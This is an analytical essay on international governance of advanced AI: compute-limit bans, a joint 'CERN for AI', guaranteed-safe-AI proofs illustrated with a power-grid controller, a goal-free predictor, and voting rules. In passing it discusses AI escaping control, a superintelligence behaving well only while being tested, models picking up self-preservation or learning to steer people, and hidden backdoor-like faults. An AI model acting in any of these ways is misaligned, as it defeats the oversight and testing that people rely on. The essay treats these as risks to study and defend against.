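| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

The limit would have to be 27 or 216 times lower after three years. A small company could then exceed it with a few racks of equipment. Governments can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and electricity use, but they would have to search for 16 chips through sales records, informers and the police.

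Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. A new method that did not depend on huge training runs might make a compute limit useless with almost no warning.

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues would also try to stop the improvement. Their treaty would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and would let training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and give written approval before any such run began. The treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. If there were a security risk, the head of the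 treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need both countries' approval.

They admit that banning research is controversial, but argue that without a ban, ordinary computers would become dangerous within a few years and no tolerable system of inspection could keep up. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A state can interview that many people, though it would have more trouble finding out what they discuss in private.

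A joint project has a purpose beyond rewarding states that comply with the ban. If the ban can hold for only a limited time, somebody has to use that time to learn how to build AI safely. A joint laboratory with the best equipment could also employ many of the people who might otherwise help someone break the ban. MAGIC would bar its scientists from joining similar projects after they left. But algorithms would still improve elsewhere, and any efficient method that leaked from the laboratory would weaken the ban further.

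Supporters of a ban can also answer that states could still benefit under one. Under MIRI's treaty, people could keep using existing AI models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for larger training runs in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. Only members could own the most sensitive chips. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to computing facilities. These are all forms of b, and none requires a joint frontier laboratory.

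Under a ban without joint development, the benefits to countries that comply may not grow. A country that obeyed the ban for 20 years would still have much the same general AI as at the start, while secretly building something better would become more rewarding and less expensive. Barnett and Scher (2025) recognise some of this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rate a worldwide halt as carrying a low risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war, but they also call it "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy", and list slow benefits among its drawbacks.

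### Why a joint project without a ban may not help

In the race model, a new laboratory that competes with existing developers is an extra team. In the example above, adding a third team increased the risk of disaster from 67% to 75%. Merging existing teams would lower the risk. The frontier laboratory that seven European governments have launched adds a developer, while Brundage's plan would combine several, though people have compared both kinds of project to CERN.

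A new laboratory might still do good if it discovered safety methods and gave them away. Rendall and colleagues think collaborative safety research could succeed where more ambitious schemes failed, because no state wants a rival to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If one state worked out how to control advanced AI and published the method, others would probably copy it.

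How far this works depends on how much performance is lost by making a system safe. A lock does not make a warhead less powerful, so a government gives up little by fitting one. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safe AI designs to carry a "safety tax" in speed and ability, and competition to favour systems that avoid it. A safety method that reduced performance only slightly would spread without a ban, but one that reduced it a lot probably would not. The greater the loss, the more the joint project needs rivals to be restricted.

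Some critics call a CERN for AI a distraction. They expect a new laboratory to do little for safety, and they think the leading companies would never agree to the merger and pause that would help. They argue that political will and enforcement are missing, so campaigners should ask directly for legal prohibitions ("red lines") on the most dangerous kinds of AI.

These critics are right that a laboratory alone does not supply the missing restraint, and that asking for a ban is clearer than hoping to reach one through a research project. They also point out that international rules have often come before the bodies that work out the details, as when the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer preceded the specific limits of the Montreal Protocol. Finke is more cautious about this case because the Vienna Convention at first imposed no binding limits on emissions, and AI develops far faster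 than the ozone layer was thinning. The slow start that worked for ozone might therefore fail for AI.

The distraction argument is weaker against MAGIC, which includes a ban from the outset. A campaign for red lines faces most of the same political resistance, because companies and governments object more to the ban than to the laboratory. The critics have not shown that states would accept a ban more readily without a share in the laboratory.

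### One supervised project or several

A single project poses less total risk than several equally risky ones. If five independent developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single developer. Rendall and colleagues point out that when several actors disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides what happens to everyone.

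Hausenloy and colleagues also argue for supervising development from inside, because a model can gain dangerous abilities during training, and testing the finished model may be too late. They want constant oversight and the power to abort a run at the first sign of trouble. Inspectors could do this at several companies, but it would be easier at one site with no commercial deadlines. Finke expects a unified project to let its members choose how much effort to put into safety and impose new restrictions whenever they want.

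The arithmetic leaves out some drawbacks of concentrating development in one project. Several laboratories may try different approaches to safety and notice one another's mistakes. A monopoly would also give whoever controlled it enormous power, so its voting rules are part of the safety case.

The most serious objection to the exemption is that if nobody can be sure a system above the compute limit is safe, it does not matter who builds it. An AI that would escape from a company would also escape from an international organisation, however good its guards. If each developer in the five-developer example had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 5%, the combined risk would be almost 100%, and reducing five developers to one would lower it only to 90%.

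Critics say supporters of MAGIC face a dilemma in letting only the joint project cross the limit. If the limit is low enough that crossing it is known to be harmless, every state will ask to cross it for important projects of its own. If the limit is high enough for crossing it to be dangerous, the joint project should not cross it either. The exemption is also a political problem, because the public can understand a rule with no exceptions, but a government may find it hard to explain why something too dangerous for its own scientists is safe for an organisation abroad.

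Scher and colleagues give a technical reason for thinking supervision would not be enough. Engineers usually learn by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Once an AI can take control from people, a mistake may be impossible to correct. Methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one, whether a careful international team or a careless company built it.

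Supporters can reply that there may be a wide range of systems between the harmless and the fatal whose danger depends on how they are built and tested. A company in a race might move through that range quickly, while a project without competitors could take small steps and stop if necessary. MAGIC's promise to build nothing stronger until it has proof of safety is meant to answer the objection, but whether it does depends largely on whether anyone can build AI that is verified to be safe.

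If proof is never found and MAGIC keeps its promise, it will have the same effect as a ban, except that there will be an organisation with the computers, experts and legal permission to go further. Its staff and member governments may grow tired of waiting. The objection is much harder to answer for Intelsat for AGI, which could proceed without proof.

### Halt first, joint project later

MIRI's draft treaty postpones the exemption. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped anyone, including themselves, from advancing towards superintelligence. Both countries would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

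The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues write that the conditions for ending it "may include" a field of safety research with years of success behind it, wide agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and theft, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. The joint project would thus come at the end of the halt, after scientists had learned to build such systems safely.

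Finke's July 2026 paper examines how an agreement of this kind should end. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none states when its purpose has been achieved and it is no longer needed. Most say only how an unhappy member can leave. Finke therefore compares several possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI. The criteria, in order of importance, are how accurately a condition reflects a real fall in risk, how much sovereignty it leaves to states, how easily states can verify that it has been met, and whether there is a precedent for it. The table gives three of the conditions.

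| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty preserved | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |

A global project scores high on verifiability because anyone can see whether it exists. But the project only creates better conditions for safety work. It does not itself make AI safe, and its members would still have to decide when to go ahead. Progress in safety and preparedness is the better test by Finke's own priorities, because it scores higher on the two qualities Finke ranks first.

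Finke also sees a risk that the condition would never be met. Few states would be eager to create a global project, because it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become more powerful than any of its members. If the treaty required a certain country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force for everyone by staying out.

MIRI's draft offers the project only as a possibility, so Finke overstates MIRI's position by describing it as one of the conditions MIRI considers necessary. Finke also assumes that other developers would remain under the original limits after the project began. On that reading, the halt would eventually lead to something very like MAGIC.

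The two papers differ more on how long an agreement should last. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Scher and colleagues would regard a deadline as dangerous, because nobody can know how long the scientific problem will take to solve. Finke concedes that companies expecting a fixed term to end might spend it preparing to restart at full speed.

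Halting first is safer if nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI safely, because no laboratory would be allowed to try. MAGIC would probably need its exemption from the first day, since it would begin with models at the level of GPT-4, well above its own limit. However, a halt that came first would have to last without any benefits from a joint frontier project, relying instead on sanctions, access to existing AI and a widespread belief that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade governments to stop, but they also say that the political will does not yet exist.

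### Limiting the spread instead

Governments could also ask for less than a worldwide halt. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager favour non-proliferation in their 2025 survey of international AI governance, which Rendall and colleagues cite. Such an agreement would try to stop dangerous AI from spreading to more states and groups, without requiring countries that already have it to hand their programmes to a common laboratory.

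The obvious model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which has about 190 members. Under it, the existing nuclear powers agreed not to pass on their weapons, and most other countries agreed not to acquire any. Belfield's plan for controlling chips borrows from it. The leading AI powers would find an arrangement like this far easier to accept than MAGIC, because they would keep their companies and their lead, and would mainly have to police exports that they have their own reasons to restrict. Rendall and colleagues warn that an international monopoly on advanced AI would meet some of the obstacles that have long defeated plans for international control of atomic energy.

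Most observers credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons outside it. The world has lived with those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not live with even one in the case of superintelligence. Their draft therefore commits members to help stop development of superintelligence anywhere, or at least not to obstruct those who do.

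Non-proliferation would also leave the present leaders in competition, since in the race model it only prevents new teams from joining. It suits people who worry most about terrorists and reckless newcomers, but anyone more worried about what the United States, China and their companies may build while trying to beat one another would need a restraint that applied to the leaders as well.

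## What the project would build and how its safety would be checked

Exempting a joint project from a ban on advanced AI makes sense only if the project can safely do work that would be reckless elsewhere. Under the MAGIC proposal, the project would build systems that come with a proof of safety, but the proposal gives no method for doing this. Other researchers have described one, in which engineers model the world mathematically, write down what an AI must not do, and prove that the AI obeys those limits within the model. The method seems to suit an organisation whose members distrust one another, because each member can check the proof for itself. Engineers have used it on pieces of software and on controllers for machines, but not yet on a general agent.

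### MAGIC's order of work

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC build no model stronger than existing ones until it has built a provably safe model that matches them. Meanwhile, they expect its narrow scientific programs to work on problems such as cancer and ageing. MAGIC would check each result for dangers before releasing it.

The two kinds of work would probably have to run side by side. A program that predicts protein shapes does not need a general model, so MAGIC could start building one immediately, whereas a provably safe equivalent of GPT-4 might take decades. Doing both would give members something even if the harder work stalled. But much narrow science needs less computation than the ban would allow, so states could do it without MAGIC.

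The paper mentions two designs that might be easier to keep within known limits. "Cognitive emulations" would imitate human reasoning so people could predict their abilities. An "open agency" would divide the work among separate systems. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* compares this to building a factory or developing a drug. In those projects, planning, deciding, doing the work and auditing it are separate jobs, and merging them into one opaque process would be costly.

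### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests can reveal faults in an AI system but cannot rule them out. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious programmer could also hide a fault in a model so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. The paper therefore calls for developers of dangerous systems to provide a guarantee with three parts.

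The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For a system that deals with whole economies, AI would have to write most of the model and human experts would have to check it. Dalrymple and colleagues place little trust in a trained simulator that nobody can read, and more in a model that experts have fully audited.

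The model also has to represent what its makers do not know. Sometimes they know the odds, as with a component whose failure rate they have measured. When nobody can give odds, as with what a particular person will do next, the model can list a range of possible behaviours, and the AI has to be safe under all of them.

The safety specification is a formal description of which effects are acceptable. It may be only a few lines long for a machine with one job. For a general assistant it would have to define harm, which is much harder because people disagree about what counts as harm and because the consequences of advice depend on very many facts about the world.

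The verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification within the model. The best evidence is a proof that the AI never breaks the specification. A reliable upper limit on the probability of a breach is weaker but still useful. The AI can remain a black box because the proof only has to cover what it does.

### Example: a controller for a power grid

Suppose the members wanted an AI to keep an electricity grid at 50 hertz (Hz), the frequency at which the current alternates in much of the world. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. The following numbers are invented, and a real grid is far more complicated.

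The world model has one main quantity, x, which is the difference in Hz between the actual frequency and 50. Every second, the controller adjusts the power stations and changes x by an amount c(x). Faults and shifts in demand then change x by a further amount, w, which the model assumes is never more than 0.1 Hz in either direction:

x (next second) = x + c(x) + w, where |w| ≤ 0.1

The specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.5 Hz of its target, so |x| ≤ 0.5.

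Suppose the controller always removes half the difference, so that c(x) = −x/2. If the grid is within the limit now, the controller reduces the difference to at most 0.25 Hz. The disturbance can add at most 0.1 Hz, so the difference a second later is at most 0.35 Hz, which is still within the limit. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so a grid that starts within the limit never leaves it, even if every disturbance is as large as the model allows.

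If the controller is a neural network, c(x) is calculated from a huge set of learned numbers instead of a simple formula. The verifier then has to show that the network leaves a difference of no more than 0.4 Hz for every starting value between −0.5 and 0.5. It can split this range into small intervals, calculate limits on the network's output in each, and split an interval again if the limits are too loose. This is easy with one quantity, but with 100 quantities and ten intervals for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to check.

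In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann accepts that a direct proof for a neural network running a power grid may not be feasible. She suggests getting AI to search instead for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. A certificate is much easier to check than to find. One kind, a Lyapunov function, keeps falling as the system settles, like the height of a ball in a bowl. The size of x behaves this way in the example, since it halves every second when there is no disturbance.

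### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. Suppose the grid's frequency is already 0.2 Hz below target when two large power stations fail together, lowering it by another 0.45 Hz. The controller restores 0.1 Hz, which leaves the frequency 0.55 Hz below target and outside the limit. The proof is valid, but only for a world model in which such a large disturbance cannot happen.

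Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The controller takes 86,400 steps a day. If ε is one in a million, the minimum probability that it stays safe is 99.6% for an hour, about 92% for a day and only 55% for a week. Somebody still has to estimate ε.

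They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and watching for signs that the model has failed. If the grid's monitor recorded a disturbance of more than 0.1 Hz, a simpler backup controller would take over. A backup is necessary because switching off the controller of a live grid may be as dangerous as leaving it on.

The specification can be wrong too. The one in the example doesn't require the controller to keep people's lights on, so the controller could meet it by cutting off a city whenever demand rose. Engineers could limit disconnections, but then they would have to decide whether hospitals, factories or homes should lose power first. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification that only roughly captures what people want may work well in ordinary conditions but fail once a capable planner exploits it, so a more capable AI needs a more accurate specification.

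### Bargaining over the goals and the model

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had earlier described how many parties might build such a system together. He published his draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in late 2022 and now calls it largely outdated. It remains one of the more detailed accounts of how members might agree on what a shared AI should do.

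AI services would draft parts of the world model, and people would review the drafts much as programmers review code. Other services, which he calls elicitors, would help people express their wishes in the model's formal language. Some would look for outcomes that satisfied the wording but people would hate, such as the blacked-out city. Developers would then train AI systems inside the model and prove limits on their behaviour.

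A program called a bargaining solver would calculate how much each member would gain from each possible system. It would choose a system for which no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. Members would read reports on the chosen system and vote on whether to deploy it. The deployed system would run for a limited time and assign small tasks to narrower systems.

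The table shows an invented choice between three plans for two members.

| Plan | Value to member A | Value to member B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 |
| Q | 5 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 |

The solver would reject R, because both members prefer Q. To choose between P and Q, it could use the Nash bargaining solution, a common rule in economics. This rule multiplies the members' gains over what they would have without a deal and picks the option with the largest product. If each member would have 1 without a deal, P scores 7 × 2 = 14 and Q scores 4 × 4 = 16, so the solver chooses Q. If A would have 4 without a deal and B still 1, P scores 4 × 2 = 8 and Q scores 1 × 4 = 4, so the solver chooses P.

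Under this rule, a country with a strong national programme would get more of what it wanted, unless the ban had already closed that programme. Each member would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it disliked an unfavourable plan. The mathematics cannot determine who counts as a member or how much weight each one has. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie ask whether the members should be countries, religions, companies or even future generations.

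They also quote Dalrymple as saying that members could bring different models of the world. In the grid example, suppose one member thinks disturbances never exceed 0.1 Hz and another thinks they may reach 0.25 Hz. The controller that halves the difference satisfies both, because 0.25 + 0.25 is exactly 0.5. If a third member insists on allowing for 0.3 Hz, the proof fails, but a controller that removes three-quarters of the difference would satisfy all three. The members need not agree about the world if they can find a system that is safe under everyone's model. As they add more models, though, fewer systems will pass, and one very pessimistic member could block them all.

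### Can members check the proof without trusting one another?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe AI would help parties cooperate with very little trust, and compare it to the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. American and Chinese engineers could each write their own checker and run it on their own computers. If they relied on tests instead, they would have to trust whoever had chosen the tests and reported the results.

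Even if a proof's logic is sound, outsiders need good reason to believe that it applies to the system the project is actually running, as Ammann points out. A member might check a proof about a harmless network while the host country ran a different network on the project's machines. Somebody would have to inspect those machines, or build hardware that could show what it was running.

Secrecy also makes proofs harder to check. To check a proof about a particular neural network, a member would normally need the network's weights, which the project most needs to protect. Giving every member a copy would let them all check the proof, but it would also make the model easy to steal. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ammann includes them among the techniques that might help, but says they need more work before they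 suit systems of this size.

The members would also have to understand the world model, which a small program cannot do for them. Kolly and Segerie report a claim that only three people fully understood the mathematics Dalrymple wanted to use for uncertainty. A government whose scientists could not understand the model would have to trust other scientists' judgment of it, even if its own software had verified the proof.

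The claim about low trust therefore applies to the proof but not to everything the proof depends on. Ammann similarly says that trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. This still helps a consortium, because its members could have their experts focus on checking those and would not have to trust an AI's builders about its inner workings.

The specification gives members a definite text to negotiate. A limit of 0.5 Hz is easier to discuss than a promise of "safe" AI, and every member can see when someone proposes to change it. But diplomats often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read differently, and formal language removes that option. Members who could all sign a promise to prevent harm might find that they disagree about what counts as harm when they have to define it.

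### From a gatekeeper to secure software

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The programme originally set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs before they take effect.

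In late 2025, ARIA was about to fund a team to train specialised AI for the programme when Dalrymple told the agency he would probably choose none of the applicants. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into better tools for writing models and checking proofs.

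Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. This reason matters more for MAGIC than the first. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

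There is good evidence that proofs can make software more secure. In an earlier American military programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the work of writing proofs has grown rapidly with the size of the software. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use.

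Even if those projects succeed, a general agent would still be a long way off. A firewall is an easier case because programmers can say exactly what it should block, and its world model covers mostly computers. One of the two people who wrote the 2023 explanation later reviewed the plan and regretted that nobody had built even a toy version of the whole system in two years. He gave the lack of prototypes as his main reason for not recommending more such research to policymakers. The programme will finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come afterwards.

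### A predictor without goals

LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without having goals. LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. LawZero plans to increase the system's intelligence while limiting its goals and its means to act.

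*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the danger in current AI to how companies train it. Models learn to imitate people and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Companies then reward the models for answers that people like, which can teach the models to steer people instead of informing them.

Scientist AI would avoid imitation by labelling its training data, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. If a newspaper says that a bridge is safe, the system would learn that the newspaper made this claim. It would separately use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the bridge is safe.

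They would also train the predictor without ever rewarding it for what happens after it answers. It would learn to explain a fixed set of data, as a scientist might explain old measurements. It could predict that a forecast of bank failures would cause a panic, but training would give it no incentive to cause or prevent one.

A separate guardrail would compare the risk of answering a question with the risk of staying silent. Suppose the odds of some harm were 1 to 10,000 if the system stayed silent and 1 to 1,000 if it answered. That is a tenfold rise, or about 2.3 on the paper's logarithmic scale, so the system would stay silent if its limit were 2.

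The main result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues reason that a disaster would take many coordinated errors, that few possible predictors would make them, and that nothing in the training would make those errors more likely. As a rough illustration, if a disaster required 20 answers to be wrong in a particular direction, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong that way, the chance of all 20 being wrong would be 10⁻²⁰. The chance would be far higher if a single flaw in training could cause all 20 errors, so the result depends heavily on the paper's assumptions about training.

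The result covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It does not rule out ordinary errors, deliberate misuse, or dangers from agents that someone builds around the predictor. The result also measures harm by what could reasonably be predicted from the data, so the guarantee might not cover a hazard that is missing from the data. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but does not provide a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team is proposing experiments to test its assumptions.

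This kind of guarantee would be harder for consortium members to check than a proof about a finished controller. They would have to confirm how the project had labelled its data and that it had never rewarded the predictor for the effects of its answers. To do that, they would have to watch the training from start to finish or trust someone who had. A joint project at a single site might let them do this, but a government could not check the guarantee afterwards by running a small program in its own capital.

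### Testing instead of proof

Intelsat for AGI would rely on testing to check safety, so its companies could keep their existing methods, including rewarding AI systems for good outcomes, which Bengio and colleagues consider dangerous.

Enough tests can support strong claims about ordinary faults. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million uses in a row without a failure. These uses also have to resemble later ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that passes its tests and then meets drivers who have learned to behave more aggressively around it. A superintelligence would change its surroundings much more than a car does. If it could tell it was being tested, it might also behave well until the test was over.

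The case for testing is that it works on existing systems. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend using evaluations alongside more ambitious methods, because nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive. A project that accepted only proofs might have nothing to offer for decades. Relying on tests could let it share useful AI much sooner, but its members would have to accept a risk that nobody could measure well.

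### Would verified systems be useful enough?

Ammann estimates that verified AI for jobs such as balancing power grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. But ARIA generally releases its tools as open-source software, so a country could run its grid with them and still train forbidden models. The tools therefore give countries little reason to join MAGIC.

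Verified systems could help more directly by making the ban easier to enforce. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in certain places or that inspectors can switch off remotely. They also describe an AI manager for data centres that would have to obey legal limits on computation. With better enforcement, a smaller shared benefit could be enough to keep the members together.

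The benefits that only MAGIC could supply would have to come from more general systems. One critic, commenting on the 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan, thought it implausible that anyone could use this method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which he considered close to the minimum a useful AI should be able to manage. Very cautious specifications would also rule out some good things. Dalrymple hoped to define safety partly as not crossing certain boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. Kolly and Segerie report that his system could then protect people from violence and pandemics but probably could not treat their cancer, because treatment would happen inside the boundary. MAGIC would therefore have to leave cancer to its narrow programs.

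The ban might also make verified systems harder to build. Kolly and Segerie expected the plan to need AI close to human level to write the world model, and ARIA dropped its own training work because companies were improving their models so quickly. MAGIC would stop that progress and start again from about the level of GPT-4. As a partial solution, Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a powerful AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it communicate only with a program that checks proofs. This limited training would keep the AI from learning much about people, so it could write proofs but not the world model.

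A general predictor like Scientist AI looks more promising as something to offer members. It could suggest hypotheses, forecast the effects of policies and judge whether another AI's plan was dangerous. The project could keep the predictor on its own computers and send out only the answers, so it could refuse to serve a country that broke the ban. Members would have to do without AI that runs companies or factories by itself, and they would have to trust how the project had trained the predictor. Until someone builds and tests one, governments would be giving up their own programmes for a benefit of unknown size.

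## Who would govern the project

Countries that gave up their own frontier programmes would want a say in the shared one. How much say they got would depend on who could join, how the project counted votes, who did the technical work and who could stop it. These choices have to fit together, because a vote on the budget gives a country little control over a dangerous training run that it cannot halt.

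### Who may join

Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join MAGIC's treaty but give very few people access to its laboratory. MAGIC would choose its scientists for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to draw them from many countries. Hausenloy and colleagues think countries without access to the research would still join, because they would gain economically and be safer.

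They also expect membership to give a voice to countries that would otherwise be left behind. But their paper does not propose a voting rule or specify who would direct the laboratory. Most members would know little about the work they were supposed to influence. Having a citizen on the staff would not help much, because under MAGIC's secrecy rules a Brazilian scientist, for example, could go to prison for telling Brazil's government about a dangerous experiment.

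Intelsat for AGI would concentrate power in its nine founders. Forethought chooses five English-speaking countries because they already share secret intelligence, and four others for their place in the chip industry. Taiwan matters at least as much to that industry, but Forethought leaves it out as a founder in the hope that China might then join. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. China would not be a founder either, because the author presumes the United States would refuse.

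Other governments could join by buying shares. Very large companies could buy them too, but without votes. The author concedes that this arrangement would be unjust to most of the world's people, but accepts it because the plan probably cannot work without the United States, which would not agree to have less influence. This reasoning appears in a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the same note.

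Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives further reasons to prefer a coalition of democracies to a project run by every country. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Forethought also argues that most of the gain comes from avoiding a dictator. Replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people raises the number represented more than a hundred-million-fold, while including all 8 billion people would raise it only about another tenfold.

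This comparison makes sense if the aim is to represent a variety of values. It is less convincing if every person has a separate claim to be heard, because about nine in ten people live outside the founding countries. A project led by the United Nations would include them. Forethought expects it to be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but harder to set up and vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council.

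### Counting the votes

If every member had a veto, the project might often fail to agree. Suppose each of nine founders is 90% likely to approve a proposal, and they decide independently. All nine would approve it only 39% of the time, but at least six would do so 99% of the time.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes the same trade-off in existing bodies. States join more readily when they have a veto, but decisions take longer. Majority voting is quicker, but states that expect to lose votes are reluctant to join. Weighted voting attracts powerful states, but it exposes weaker ones to exploitation, and members tend to comply less. The overview took about 20 hours to produce and draws heavily on conversations with language models, so it is more reliable on these broad patterns than on the details.

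Intelsat for AGI would weight votes by share of ownership. It would reserve 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, meaning those that respect its limits on AI development, whether or not they join. It would divide half of these shares equally among those countries and half by population. It would sell another 23% in stages to help pay for successive training runs. The table shows how votes would depend on who bought that 23%, assuming that countries in good standing can vote.

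| Holder | Equity | Votes if countries buy all the shares for sale | Votes if companies buy them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Buyers of the remaining shares | 23% | 23% | 0% |

Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include choosing a contractor, limiting the goals the AI may have, deploying a model and amending the treaty.

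If countries bought all the shares, the founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds required for a major decision. Any four founders could block such a decision, because the remaining five would be too few to approve it. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally, four of them could block a decision with a combined 7.5% of the votes. The United States could also block one alone, since everyone else together would have only 48%.

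Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, which could give the United States more than two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only votes that somebody could cast, the total would fall from 100 to 77. The United States would then have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would also have that share on the first day, before the project had sold any of the 23%. Countries would have to buy more than one percentage point of the equity to bring the United States below two-thirds.

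Only the founders' rule would then restrain the United States, by requiring five of the other eight founders to agree. Yet the draft treaty at the end of the note omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 67.5%, could rewrite such a treaty alone. Selling the shares to countries would not fully solve the problem. If China bought all 23%, it and the United States would together have 75% and could outvote the other eight founders.

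The draft is also unclear about whether the 10% of shares reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would own shares but not vote. In that case, the United States would have 58% to 78% of the votes, depending on who bought the shares for sale.

The drafters could fix most of this by counting every share in the total and putting the founders' rule in the treaty. They could also raise the threshold. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, amendments need 85% of the votes. The United States has enough votes to block an amendment there but far too few to pass one.

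Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes so that no country could gain power by increasing its population. Advanced AI might make very fast population growth possible, especially if digital minds counted as citizens. Giving every country one vote would also avoid this problem, but about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares could also become very unfair as populations changed.

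### Who does the technical work

MAGIC would set up a new laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its computers, funding and reputation to attract the best researchers, who could not legally do such work anywhere else. The staff would answer to the member states rather than to shareholders. But a new laboratory would need time to build teams that can manage very large training runs, and several companies already have such teams. In a variant of MAGIC with several laboratories, each would set its own scientific direction, which would make it more likely that one of them found a safe design.

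Intelsat for AGI would hire companies instead. The members would choose the contractors and own the resulting models. Belfield also favours working with companies. He argues that buying them outright could cost trillions of dollars and that seizing them would provoke legal and political battles. The US government has also had little experience of large state-run projects for decades. Companies that could profit from the work would have a reason to cooperate.

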